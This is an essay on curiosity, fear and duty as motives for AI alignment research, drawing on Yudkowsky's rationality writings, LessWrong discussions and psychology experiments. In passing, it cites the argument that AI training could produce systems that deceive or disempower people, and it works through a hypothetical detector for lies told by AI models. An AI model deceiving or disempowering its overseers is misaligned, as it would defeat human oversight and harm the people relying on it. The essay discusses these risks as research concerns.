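# Curiosity, Yudkowsky's first virtue of rationality, as a motive for AI alignment research

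## What Yudkowsky wrote about curiosity

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on how people reason and how they go wrong. An edited selection of 333 posts came out in 2015 as the ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. According to LessWrong's *Rationality*, the book introduces the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI and much of the effective altruism movement. LessWrong is the central website of what EA Forum's *Rationality community* describes as a social and intellectual community interested in probability, cognitive bias and threats to human survival.

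AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and the research on that problem. Cotra argues in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* that current training methods could make it hard to avoid advanced systems developing goals that may lead them to deceive or disempower people. The AI professor David Krueger recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, among people who had read Yudkowsky on reasoning before they read anything on AI.

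Yudkowsky's "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" (2006) is a short essay in the style of a martial arts manual, with a paragraph of aphorisms for each virtue, starting with curiosity.

### The first virtue

Yudkowsky writes that "a burning itch to know is higher than a solemn vow to pursue truth." He sets two conditions for feeling this itch: a person must be ignorant and must want to stop being ignorant.

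The first condition, ignorance, needs a small correction, because someone who lacks the answer but feels sure they have it is ignorant and yet feels no itch to know. Yudkowsky addresses this case in his next sentence, where he writes that if in your heart you believe that you already know, your questioning will be "purposeless". He therefore requires that people know they lack the answer. His second condition rules out those who know this but would rather stay ignorant.

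Because curiosity includes the wish to end one's ignorance, Yudkowsky concludes that it "seeks to annihilate itself". A curious person wants the answer, and stops being curious about the question once they have it. Someone who savours a mystery, and would be a little sorry to see it solved, is therefore not curious in this sense. Neither is someone who modestly confesses ignorance and leaves it there, and Yudkowsky tells the reader to be wary of such people. A researcher who remarks that nobody really understands what happens inside a neural network, but doesn't try to find out, admits ignorance without showing any wish to end it.

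Yudkowsky gives no argument in this paragraph for ranking an itch above a vow, but he gives one at the end of the essay. There he imagines someone who treats rationality as a duty and thinks the duty is to believe the words of a Great Teacher. The Teacher says that the sky is green, and the pupil looks up, sees blue, and dutifully believes it is green. A vow binds a person to a particular idea of how to seek truth, and if that idea is wrong, keeping the vow more strictly makes things worse. Someone who simply wants to know the colour of the sky is more likely to notice the mistake. Later summaries tend to lose this contrast. LessWrong's page on virtues defines curiosity as "the burning desire to pursue truth", which takes "burning" from Yudkowsky's description of the itch and "pursue" from his description of the vow.

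Curiosity is the first of the eleven virtues Yudkowsky names, but he places a nameless twelfth "before these eleven" and calls it the void in the closing list. He explains it through the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who taught that every parry and every touch of the blade should carry the intention to cut the enemy. In the same way, every step of reasoning should aim at the correct answer. Under scholarship, the eleventh virtue, Yudkowsky also warns that the art of rationality "must have a purpose other than itself". He therefore praises the itch to know but also demands something beyond it.

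### Duty, not fear

Yudkowsky discusses fear under the second virtue, relinquishment, rather than under curiosity. Relinquishment is the readiness to give up mistaken beliefs and the emotions that rest on them. His example is an iron moving towards your face. Fear is a mistake if the iron is cool, and so is calm if it is hot. His rule is "Evaluate your beliefs first and then arrive at your emotions." By that standard, a researcher with good grounds to expect a disaster from AI is right to be afraid, and a calm colleague would need to justify being calm.

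The example treats belief as all or nothing. A LessWrong reader, royf, objected in a comment on *Why Truth?*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, that one can be nearly certain the iron is cool and still reasonably fear it, because a burn is far worse than a needless flinch. This seems right, and it leaves the example even further from implying that a good reasoner should never be frightened, since even a modest probability can warrant fear when the loss would be large enough.

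"Curiosity, not fear" is therefore a later reading, and alignment writers have seldom, if ever, cited the essay for it. *Curiosity*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, lists 42, the latest from April 2026. None has "fear" in its title, and the only one whose title mentions AI safety is about the behaviour of AI systems, not researchers. Titles are a crude measure, but the closest thing to an alignment text built on the virtues also supports this conclusion. *How to make someone who has a shot at creating technical foundations* is an undated, unsigned list of skills for alignment researchers, with remarks credited to "Eliezer" and "Anna". It recommends getting curious as a protection against false explanations and motivated cognition (reasoning towards a conclusion one would like). Writers who think fear is a poor motive for research argue this on other grounds.

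### Three reasons to want the truth

Yudkowsky (2006) discussed the contrast between curiosity and duty more fully in *Why Truth?*, a blog post of 27 November. He distinguished three motives for seeking truth and observed that each one leads a person to put questions in a different order.

Someone motivated by curiosity ranks questions by how intriguing they are. To them, a hard problem with a high chance of failure may be worth more effort than an easy one because it is more fun.

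Someone with a practical goal, such as building an airplane or buying chocolate milk, has what philosophers call an instrumental motive, because they want the truth for the sake of something else. Such a person ranks questions by how useful they expect the answers to be, which depends on how likely an answer is to change a choice and how much the choice matters. In an invented example, the milk is worth 10 points to a shopper, the effort of walking to the local grocery takes away 1, and the walk to a distant shop that always has milk takes away 4. If the grocery stocks it half the time, going there yields 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average and the distant shop yields 10 − 4 = 6, so an uninformed shopper takes the long walk. A shopper who could first find out whether the grocery had milk would average 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5. The answer is therefore worth 1.5 points, and a phone call is worth making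 if the effort takes away less than that. If the grocery instead stocks the milk 99 times in 100, the shopper averages 8.97 with the answer and 8.90 without it, so the answer is worth about a twentieth as much as before, though the question is just as interesting.

The third motive is moral. People who think truth-seeking is noble, or a duty, rank questions by which truths they think are important in principle or by when they think the duty is strongest. They are also more likely to demand that others seek the truth. Yudkowsky accepted the moral ideal but distrusted it as a motive, because people learn bad habits of thought as part of the duty. His example was Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who stays calm whatever happens and puts the odds of survival at 2.234% on a ship that nearly always survives. People who think of reason this way get the wrong answer and then protest that they behaved correctly.

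Alignment research can start from any of the three motives. The instrumental motive is the obvious one for a person who wants to prevent a catastrophe and needs to know whether some safeguard works. In the older wording of *Why Truth?*, Yudkowsky also counted as "morality" the belief that truth-seeking is everyone's duty because it matters to society. A researcher can move without noticing from needing a particular answer to feeling obliged to be the sort of person who seeks answers.

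The older wording also matters because two versions of the post are in circulation, and they differ on the point for which people are likely to quote it. MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality"* (2018) described the book's opening sequence, which includes the post, as "substantially reorganized and rewritten". The LessWrong announcement, *New edition of Rationality*, mentioned a plan to put the new text on the site too. LessWrong now dates the post 2006, although much of the wording is from 2018. The 2015 ebook is much closer to the original, since old comments, which the site labels as responses to a previous version, quote sentences that appear in the ebook but not on the current page.

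Both versions describe the three motives and the different order in which each leads a person to take up questions. Only the older text defends curiosity against the charge that, as an emotion, it has no part in reason. Yudkowsky answered that an emotion is irrational only if it rests on bad thinking, and he quoted the passage about the hot iron to support this. He thus treated both curiosity and warranted fear as emotions a rational person may have. Only the newer text calls curiosity the "most foundational" of the three motives. LessWrong's *Less Wrong 2006 Articles Summaries* covers the original post and gives no such ranking. That ranking was almost certainly added in the 2018 edition, so anyone who cites it as Yudkowsky's view in 2006, when he wrote the essay on the virtues, has the date wrong.

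Both versions also contain a warning. Pure curiosity, Yudkowsky wrote, "may not linger too long on verifying its answers" once the mystery has gone. People were curious long before there was science, and campfire tales of gods and heroes satisfied them. In his account, this changed when people discovered that some ways of thinking let them manipulate the world. When an airplane falls out of the sky, its builder learns that something was wrong with the aerodynamics, but a satisfying story about flight cannot fail in this way.

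This admission is more serious than its mild wording suggests. If curiosity ends when a person has an answer, then in practice it ends when they believe they have one, even if the belief is false. The self-annihilation that Yudkowsky admired in 2006 is therefore also curiosity's weak point. Philosophers have criticized curiosity more harshly. *Curiouser and Curiouser* (McMullin, 2025) examines why Heidegger treated it as a kind of epistemic vice, when most present-day accounts treat it as a virtue. Yudkowsky's complaint is narrower, since he admired curiosity but wanted something else to check the answers it leads to.

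### Something to protect

In *Something to Protect*, published on 30 January 2008, Yudkowsky argued that skilled reasoners start with "a desperate need to succeed" at something that matters more to them than comfort or pride. He took the motif from Japanese fiction, in which heroes draw their power from a person they want to protect, whereas heroes in American comics get their power first and then look for a use for it.

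Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with a choice between two rescue plans. The first saves 400 of 500 people for certain. The second has a 90% chance of saving all 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Many people prefer the first and think it the rational choice, although the second saves 450 on average. Yudkowsky then supposes that the reader's daughter is one of the 500, without saying which one. Her chance of survival is 80% under the first plan and 90% under the second. A parent who cares more about her than about being a rational person will work out these odds and may learn that their old idea of rationality was wrong, but a parent who takes pride in that idea has a reason to avoid the calculation.

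Yudkowsky offered himself as evidence. He had grown up with a strong belief that he *ought* to be rational, and it had made him an above-average reasoner of a traditional kind "and nothing more". He improved further only when he had something terribly important to do. One man's recollection, a sentence or two on the history of science, and a device from fiction hardly support the sweeping claim that nobody masters the art until more than their life is at stake. The narrower claim, that pride in one's methods makes it hard to see them fail, holds without his personal story.

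Some readers have read this essay as a call to fear. A community summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Something to Protect*, says that only "something really scary" makes people override their intuitions with mathematics. Yudkowsky's own wording is about importance. When he discusses what is scary, he means standing alone against a crowd, and the cause has to matter enough to outweigh that fear.

He did not name the cause in the essay, explaining in the comments that doing so would have turned a piece on rationality into propaganda. A year later, in "The Thing That I Protect", which MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect* dates to 7 February 2009, he named it as the future of humanity, which he believed could be far better than its past. He hoped to protect that future through Friendly AI, his term at the time for an AI that would carry human values forward intact, but he stressed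 that this project was not the thing he protected. He expected humanity to "lose, hard" if something more powerful than people and without their values came into existence. But he wrote that the thought of children growing up in a world that had ended present sorrows was what brought tears to his eyes. The need he described in "Something to Protect" therefore involves at least as much attraction to a good future as dread of losing it.

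### Whether the two conflict

Yudkowsky puts curiosity at the foundation in one place and desperate need in another. Considering what each motive is meant to do resolves most of the apparent contradiction.

A parent who believes that reason always prefers a sure thing is not curious about the choice between the rescues, because they think they already know the answer. When their daughter is in danger, they have a reason to admit that they might not, which is the first condition of curiosity. Curiosity alone would never have led them to it. The second condition is wanting the true answer more than a comforting one, and need does not guarantee that. Yudkowsky saw this risk and added that, however much one professes to love usefulness, one should never deliberately believe a useful falsehood. He also granted that nobody becomes an adept without enjoying truth, since there can't be many master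 composers who hate music.

The skills list for alignment researchers makes much the same division. It places "Something to Protect" and the virtue of the void under the drive to win, as the source of energy for a task that may take decades. It places curiosity under the skills of thinking, as a state to return to when one's reasoning has gone bad.

One disagreement remains, over which question to work on, because an intriguing problem may not be a useful one. "Why Truth?" gives no rule for choosing between the two. Yudkowsky did give one in 2008, when he wrote that the aesthetics of rationality should be strictly subordinate to the higher cause. The 2018 remark about foundations leans the other way, but it reads more like a shift of emphasis than a change of mind, since the old warning about verification still appears a few paragraphs above it. For such conflicts, the skills list advises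 researchers never to begin a major undertaking that bores them. If conceptual work has become boring but is too important to drop, it advises them to ask how that happened, because "something must be wrong". This is shrewd advice for mathematics, but it assumes that important questions are interesting when one sees them properly, which nobody has shown.

Both motives are also hard to acquire on purpose. A reader called Nominull commented under "Something to Protect" that he had no desperately important cause, that Yudkowsky had forbidden him to just pick one, and that what he desperately wanted was to believe true things. He asked whether he was doomed. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that he could not answer from experience, because "Mine just fell into my lap." A few months earlier, in "The Meditation on Curiosity", Yudkowsky had written that nobody can produce curiosity just by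 willing it.

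## How to become curious about a research question

Yudkowsky wrote in *The Meditation on Curiosity* (2007) that people can't will themselves to be curious, any more than they can will a cold foot to feel warm. He and others mostly suggest indirect methods. Researchers who don't feel curious about a question can change what they attend to, or which test they run next, and see whether interest follows.

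Researchers can also carry on out of duty, and sometimes duty is their only motive. Yudkowsky thought that people who inquire out of duty tend to stop too early. He borrowed a distinction from the novelist Roger Zelazny between wanting to be an author and wanting to write. People who criticize their own beliefs out of duty want to *have investigated*, so that they can say afterwards that their faith is not blind, but they may not want to investigate.

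### How duty ends an inquiry

Yudkowsky calls the result motivated stopping, which means ending an inquiry once it has given the comfort one wanted from it. A person thinks of an objection to their belief, finds a counterargument, and moves on to the next objection. After a few of these, they feel they have done their duty and stop. They wanted to relieve the discomfort of calling themselves rational without ever having questioned the belief, and now they have. Their stated confidence is high enough to justify keeping their plans, but not so high that colleagues question it.

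Someone can raise real objections to their own belief, answer each one soundly, and still go wrong by always stopping once they have a reply that defends the belief. A research team that lists four limitations of its method, answers each in a sentence and changes nothing may have done this, and a reader of the finished paper could hardly tell.

Yudkowsky's first remedy for someone investigating out of duty is to look for sparks of real interest, or even for plain ignorance that they would like to end. He also recommends looking for painful possibilities that they flinch away from, because people often have not examined these. If an argument is not new, he asks why they are paying attention to it, since they may be rehearsing old support for a belief or attacking the belief where it is strongest.

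### Choosing a test that could change your mind

Another of Yudkowsky's remedies uses a rule of probability called the conservation of expected evidence. The average of a person's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal their present belief. Anyone who expects, on average, to be more confident after looking at the evidence should be more confident already.

Suppose a researcher has built a lie detector for AI models, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements the model represents as false. It works on the kinds of lies used to develop it, and the researcher is 70% sure it also works on new kinds. They have time for one test.

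In Test A, the researcher tries the detector on a very different kind of lie. A detector that works on new cases would pass 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 40% of the time. The chance of a pass is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. After a pass, the researcher should be 0.63 / 0.75 = 84% sure that the detector works, and after a failure, 0.07 / 0.25 = 28% sure.

Test B uses new examples of the old kinds of lies. The pass rate is 95% if the researcher's hypothesis is true and 90% if it is false, so a pass is 93.5% likely whatever the researcher hopes for. A pass would raise their belief in the hypothesis to about 71%, and a failure would lower it to about 54%.

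Both tests satisfy the rule. For A, 0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 28 = 70, and for B, 0.935 × 71.1 + 0.065 × 53.8 ≈ 70. But test A moves the researcher's belief by an average of 21 percentage points, up or down, while test B moves it by about 2. The average shift is about ten times as large in A because the gap between the pass rates is ten times as wide (50 points against 5).

According to Yudkowsky, curious people gravitate to the inquiries most likely to shift their beliefs, or to those least like the ones they have already tried. They would pick A by either criterion. Someone who mainly wants to have tested the detector will prefer B, because it has a 93.5% chance of producing a success to report, and even after a failure they would still think the detector probably works. If the results were independent, ten passes in a row on separate tests like B would raise their confidence in the detector only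 from 70% to 80%, less than a single pass on A would.

A purely practical researcher would also choose A in this case, if the two tests required the same resources. If they plan to rely on the detector whenever they are more than 50% sure of it, neither result of test B can change what they do.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the possible rises and falls in belief should balance on average, so a researcher can honestly expect a pass without having prejudged anything. In test A, belief rises by 14 points three times out of four and falls by 42 points one time in four. Yudkowsky's phrase "evenly poised to shift in either direction" sounds as if a rise and a fall should be equally likely, but he adds the words "on average" a little later.

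After choosing test A, the researcher will probably still hope for a pass. Yudkowsky offers the Litany of Tarski for this, which a person adapts to whatever they are anxious about. In his example, someone with a locked box that may hold a diamond says that they want to believe it holds one if it does, and to believe it doesn't if it doesn't. The person then thinks about the unwelcome case and the advantage of knowing about it. For the lie detector, the advantage is that the researcher won't rely on a faulty detector to check a later, more dangerous model.

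### Muehlhauser's three steps

Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013), expanded these hints into a training routine in *Get Curious* (2012). The essay is about reasoning in general, and most of its examples concern diet. He presented the method as something to try and warned readers not to take it as science.

The first step is to feel that you don't already know the answer. Muehlhauser suggests thinking of a question you clearly can't answer, such as who wrote the Voynich manuscript (an undeciphered medieval book), and noticing how not knowing feels. You then try to feel the same way about the question you want to be curious about. If you start to feel certain again, you return to the manuscript and repeat the exercise. A second exercise is to recall things you were confident about and got wrong, preferably ones similar to your present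 belief.

The second step is to want the answer, and it has four exercises. You picture the consequences of being wrong, including those of staying ignorant. You make a separate plan for each way the world might be, and notice that the plans differ. For the lie detector, one plan might be to screen new models with it, and the other to find out what it has been detecting instead of lies. It is hard to hold both plans in mind without wondering which one you need. The last two exercises are to recite the Litany of Tarski and the Litany of Gendlin. With the second, you remind yourself that whatever is true is already so and that admitting it makes nothing worse.

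The third step is to find the answer, by a quick test or from the right book. Muehlhauser wrote the least about this step. He thought that people who master the first two steps will usually work out the third, while many who are well equipped for the third get wrong answers because they can't do the first two.

The weakest instruction is to "push the 'reset' button" on existing beliefs. One reader objected that people shouldn't forget what they already know, and should doubt a belief only when they find a reason to. In the lie detector example, a researcher who resets from 70% to 50% and then sees the detector pass test A ends up at 69%. That is slightly below where they started, even though the result was favorable, because the reset discarded the evidence behind the 70%. The exercise is safer if the researcher uses it only to evoke a feeling of uncertainty and keeps the probability unchanged,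 since even 70% leaves plenty to be uncertain about.

Another reader worried that someone who becomes intensely curious during a long drive, with no way to find the answer, may only learn to associate the question with frustration. This reader planned to put the reminder beside a research to-do list and do the exercises at the start of each block of work, which seems better than making them part of a morning routine.

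### When you only want the problem to go away

Muehlhauser's steps start from a question the person already has. Researchers often have a nuisance instead, such as a method that keeps failing. Logan Strohl's *Catching the Spark* is partly for people in this position, who know what they want to fix but think "I just want to make the problem go away!" It describes the first stage of a longer method of patient observation that Strohl calls naturalism, after nineteenth-century naturalists.

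First you write a short statement of roughly what you believe about the question. Strohl calls this a story, and it has to be something that could be true or false. Then you spend five or ten minutes listing its assumptions, including ones so obvious that you would normally never write them down. You go through the list wondering whether each is right, notice which ones catch your interest, and turn those into questions. You choose what to pursue only after that.

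Strohl's worked example began when Strohl was puzzled by the Pythagorean theorem while designing a greenhouse roof. The story was "I want mastery over the relative arrangements of physical properties", and Strohl found two dozen assumptions in it. The first questions that followed were rather diligent, such as "What do I mean by mastery?" They became livelier, and Strohl eventually asked what would happen if someone tried to understand geometry by building a shed.

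Listing the obvious helps because a familiar idea feels like a single piece. As a child, Strohl thought "elemeno" in the alphabet song was one letter and couldn't understand when the teacher tried to explain. A researcher annoyed by the lie detector might write the story "the detector fails on the new model because that model hides its lies better". Its assumptions include that the new model is lying, that lies are one kind of thing, and that the detector was picking up lies in the first place. Questioning the last assumption could lead to a much better project than the repair the researcher had in mind.

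This procedure is a useful alternative to the reset button because it doesn't require anyone to pretend to know less than they do. The evidence for it is Strohl's own practice and experience of guiding others, and Strohl tells readers to keep asking what might work better for them.

### Fear as a substitute

One reader challenged the whole approach of *Get Curious*, replying that fear also forces people to look at the evidence, is "more reliable", and can be used instead when curiosity is hard to produce. Another answered that fear is powerful but far from reliable, and a poor long-term motive. A third worried that fear paralyses people, and suggested using it in short bursts, when nothing urgent needs doing and there is time to re-examine basic assumptions.

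The most specific reply came from someone who had used both curiosity and fear. They relied on curiosity for hours or days of study in a new field, and on fear when philosophizing alone, especially about AI. They explained that people overrate their own ideas and underrate other people's, so fear corrects the first error and curiosity corrects the second. This is one person's introspection, but the suggestion is sensible, because a proposal for keeping an advanced AI under control may get no clear test for years, and until then its author's suspicion may be the main check on it.

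One reader objected that picturing the consequences of being wrong can make you terrified of thinking the matter through again. They described a case where your friends think your plan is very important, you dislike the people who disagree, and wrongly changing your mind looks much worse than wrongly keeping your current view. Many alignment researchers work in similar conditions, among colleagues who share their plans and believe the stakes are enormous.

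A remark elsewhere in the thread distinguishes the fear of *being* mistaken, which makes a person check, from the fear of *learning* that one is mistaken, which keeps them from checking. Both grow as the stakes rise. Muehlhauser's exercise uses a little of the first fear to produce curiosity, as another reader noticed. The Litany of Gendlin is meant to ease the second fear.

### What experiments show

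Psychologists have tested the idea behind Muehlhauser's first step. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that people get when they notice a gap in their knowledge. On this theory, someone who knows almost nothing about a subject won't be very curious about it, because they can't see what is missing, and neither will someone who knows nearly everything.

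In *The wick in the candle of learning*, Kang and colleagues (2009) asked people 40 trivia questions and had them rate how curious they were about each answer and how confident they were that they knew it. People were most curious when they were moderately confident. In another experiment, they spent more tokens or waited longer for answers they were more curious about. *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* (Spitzer, Janz and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in 41 people using 20 of those questions, with curiosity peaking near 50% confidence, and again in 38 people using questions about COVID-19. But when people rated an answer as important, their curiosity stayed high even at low confidence. This is encouraging for alignment, where researchers know little about many of the questions that matter most.

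These experiments measured gaps that people already felt. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pointing gaps out. In two experiments, 501 and 511 people took a test on elephant conservation in Botswana and then chose whether to read or skip each of six chapters. Before each choice, half of them saw their score on that chapter's three questions. For people who had got one question right, seeing the score multiplied the odds of reading the chapter by 3.2 in the first experiment and by 8.3 in the second, where everyone knew that another test was coming. For those with two right, it had a clear effect only in the second experiment. For those with all three right, it cut the odds to less than a quarter of what they were without the score in both experiments.

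The effect may be narrower than the paper's title suggests. The main analysis left out more than half the sample, because it excluded everyone who read all the chapters or none. In the first experiment, 40% of the people who saw no scores read every chapter, compared with 30% of the people who saw scores. People may therefore have used the scores to pick the chapters they needed, without becoming more curious overall. In the second experiment, some people may simply have wanted to do well on the test.

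Research also supports picturing consequences and making plans. In *If it's important, then I'm curious*, Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo (2022) asked 300 people about ten scientific questions each. According to the British Psychological Society, people were more curious when they thought the answer would benefit them or society, and stressing a topic's social usefulness made them more curious about it. Having a practical reason to want an answer can therefore help make someone curious.

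All these participants could get their answers by turning a page or waiting a few seconds, whereas an alignment researcher may wait months and find that nobody knows. The finding that should carry over most easily comes from ten experiments by Metcalfe and colleagues, summarized by Frede and colleagues. People who had been confident of an answer and then learned it was wrong became markedly more curious about the right one. Researchers can set this up for themselves by writing down what they expect before they run a test.

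## Whether curiosity should lead when the stakes are high

A researcher who has learned to become curious still has to decide how much of their work curiosity should direct. If advanced AI might kill or disempower everyone, fear may seem a more fitting motive than curiosity, and spending months on a question because it is interesting can look irresponsible. Whether frightened people do good research is a separate question from whether their fear is justified.

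By Yudkowsky's rule about the hot iron, whether fear is appropriate depends on the evidence about AI, and many people who study that evidence expect a disaster. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who advises people against working from fear, put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 50% in a discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *A Pragmatic Vision* is a proposal by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind to judge research on the inner workings of AI models by its practical use. Another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, was surprised that Ngo's estimate was so low. Even a much lower probability would justify fear of such a loss. But researchers still have to work out what to do next, and fear may not help with that, even when it is justified.

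### The case against working from fear

Ngo (2023) argued in *From fear to excitement* that people should gradually stop working mainly to escape what they fear and start working towards what excites them. He was writing about life in general, and most of his examples come from dating, school and careers.

He gave three reasons. Fear makes it hard to start, as when students put off a big assignment because they are afraid of doing badly. It also gives poor direction, since someone who wants "anything but failure" hasn't yet decided what they do want. And it creates an inner conflict that success doesn't resolve, so someone driven by fear now will probably still be afraid when they are twice as successful.

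Ngo used a geometrical argument to support the point about steering. On a line, moving away from a danger at one end brings you closer to a goal at the other. When there are many possible directions, most ways of escaping the danger lead somewhere you don't want to be. He gave no numbers, but a simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a frightened person stands between a distant danger and a distant goal in exactly the opposite direction, and takes a step of length 1 in a random direction that leads away from the danger. The step brings them 1 closer to the goal on a line, but on average only 0.64 closer on a plane, 0.5 in three dimensions and about 0.08 in a hundred. If the goal is off to one side, the average is even lower.

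The model assumes that frightened people accept any way out. A more careful person would compare the escape routes and take the one that leads farthest from the danger, but that requires measuring how far away the danger is, which alignment researchers mostly can't do. They can tell how frightened they feel, but that feeling also fades when they hear a soothing argument or leave the field, even if the danger is as great as before.

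A reader who agreed with Ngo described how working from fear could spoil research. People who work this way know they may give up if the problem turns out to be too hard, so they have a reason to explain away each new difficulty and may end up solving an imaginary, easier version of the problem. This is motivated stopping again, but here the researcher wants to avoid despair.

Psychologists study a similar contrast between approach and avoidance motivation, as David Althaus pointed out in a comment on the post. He cited work by Roskes and colleagues (2014) as evidence that too much avoidance harms well-being and performance in the long run. He later withdrew the reference and recommended a review by Scholer and colleagues (2019), which also discusses when avoidance is useful or even works better than approach. The research he cited therefore doesn't support a blanket rule against fear, and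 Ngo didn't propose one. He thought fear could get people started, for example by pushing them through the dull prerequisites of a subject, provided they relied on it less as they went on.

Other readers thought fear should keep a permanent place. One suggested both fear, to keep people sober about the problem, and excitement, to keep them going. Another blamed the race to build AI on excitement without a foundation of caution. Someone replied that fear seemed to drive the race too. Google had dropped its more cautious policy after OpenAI and Microsoft rushed ahead, and its explanation sounded to this reader like fear of being left behind. If fear does drive the race too, neither emotion is enough by itself to make people careful.

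Excitement is also different from curiosity. A researcher excited about a safety method wants it to work, whereas a curious one wants to know whether it works. The excited researcher may have as much reason as a frightened one to avoid a test the method could fail. Ngo's post is therefore an argument against fear, but only indirectly an argument for curiosity.

### Curiosity with a practical purpose

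MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) defends curiosity more directly. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote it to close a series on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as if it stood outside its world, like a person playing a video game.

Demski and Garrabrant said that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" they favour these problems. Their main reason was the danger from AI, though they didn't connect each puzzle to a particular accident, such as a future system doing harm by being "too Bayesian". They thought that today's basic concepts of agency are wrong, because they break down for an agent inside its world, and that developers would be in a bad position if they still relied on them while building powerful systems. They didn't expect developers to correct the concepts merely by making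 systems more capable, since evolution produced human brains by brute-force search without understanding them.

They still thought it useful to approach the work from curiosity "at times". People who think only about practical impact are tempted to lean on shaky premises to reach firm conclusions early. Curious people attend to whatever confuses them and are more likely to re-check their assumptions.

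Yudkowsky made nearly the opposite complaint, warning that curious people may not spend long verifying their answers. Both complaints can be right, since curious people may stop once an answer satisfies them, and practical people may stop once they can act on it. That is a good reason to want both motives, though MIRI's only evidence was its researchers' experience.

Keeping the two apart also has a drawback. In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the first post in the series, the leader of MIRI's agent foundations team called embedded agency a "curiosity based goalpost". He avoided discussing how much the field needed each kind of research because he didn't want to seem to be justifying his own. Avoiding that question may protect a researcher's curiosity, but funders still have to answer it.

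### Play without a purpose

Some people in the field also want to protect curiosity that has no practical purpose. They worry about newcomers who drop a subject they love, such as animal behaviour, to learn machine learning because everyone around them seems to feel that the world is about to end. These newcomers may only repeat arguments they have read, without really thinking. Even real thinking, when it is urgent, can crowd out play, in the sense of following a thought without having to justify it.

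They argue that a person's sense of what is interesting contains knowledge the person can't put into words, much as a programmer may sense that code is ugly before being able to say why. Play also leads people to study different things, whereas those who defer to the same urgent plan tend to study the same things. And few people work as hard as they could, so time spent on play need not reduce the time they spend on alignment.

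The argument about different directions is the most convincing of these, because it doesn't require any particular person's taste to be good. The claim that taste reliably leads people to what matters is harder to believe. Programmers have corrected their taste over years of seeing programs break, but nobody has had comparable feedback on controlling an AI far more capable than people.

Recommending play for its benefits is also awkward, since someone who plays *in order to* do better research is still following a plan. The defenders of play know this, so they offer the benefits as a reason to permit play and say people should forget that reason while playing.

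### Discoveries whose uses nobody foresaw

In December 2025, Ngo extended the argument from individual researchers to the direction of the whole field. Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he objected to choosing research by its theory of change, an account of the steps by which it would lead to a better outcome. He wrote that important scientific contributions often come from "open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths". In a version of the claim he called provocative, he said it is nearly impossible to give a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had the theory.

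The examples show that a demand for foreseeable uses would have excluded some great work, but they don't show how often open-ended curiosity succeeds. Newton also spent years on alchemy, which is not a reason to fund curious people. Time is also a problem. Ngo disliked plans that have to work within ten years, but someone who expects dangerous AI sooner than that can't wait for people to find uses for a theory.

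David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answered the same proposal with the story of Galileo. In 1609 Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, built one, and improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the instrument showed distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then turned it from ships to the sky and found the moons of Jupiter.

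A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, since he had long wrestled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added the background about Copernicus to his text. The correction improves his argument, because it shows that although Galileo couldn't have predicted what he would see, he knew which dispute it might help to settle. Likewise, an alignment researcher who can't name an application may still have good reason to think a question is central, such as the question of how a model comes to have goals.

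Shah challenged Ngo on what the field would give up by favouring such questions. He thought incremental work could reduce the risk substantially, and that nearly all progress comes from such work. Ngo replied that he wanted more science, meaning work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Engineering might also make AI safer, but he thought counting on it meant "getting lucky", and that it could easily do harm.

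Shah found this hard to reconcile with odds of catastrophe below 50%. He expects the chance of success to follow an S-shaped curve as safety work improves, nearly flat where the situation is hopeless or already safe, and steep in the middle. On a standard S-curve, an improvement that raises the chance of success from 50% to 62% would raise a 1% chance only to 1.6%. If the odds are anywhere near even, ordinary engineering should therefore help a great deal, and neglecting it for deeper questions could be a serious mistake. Shah allowed for exceptions. For example, someone might see a 70% chance that things will almost certainly go well whatever researchers do, and a 30% chance that they will almost certainly go badly. The overall odds would then look moderate, but small improvements would hardly matter.

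### Whether curiosity made the problem

Another reply to Ngo, almost certainly by Wei Dai, questioned curiosity itself. The writer mentions an early interest in cryptocurrency and a concern with "illegible" safety problems, and Dai's LessWrong profile lists a 1998 digital currency design and a post on such problems.

Dai agreed that curiosity often leads to major discoveries. But he asked whether it had also been the main driver of AI progress, at least until commercial motives took over in recent years. If so, curiosity helped create the danger that alignment researchers are trying to avert. Dai had mostly followed his own curiosity, and he attributed the good results to luck or some skill he didn't understand. Even so, he thought his interest in early cryptocurrency might have done more harm than good.

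Ngo's premise that Newton and Darwin couldn't foresee the uses of their discoveries supports this worry, because it suggests that curious researchers can't be expected to foresee how their work might be misused. A better theory of intelligence might help people make AI safe, and it might also help them make it more powerful.

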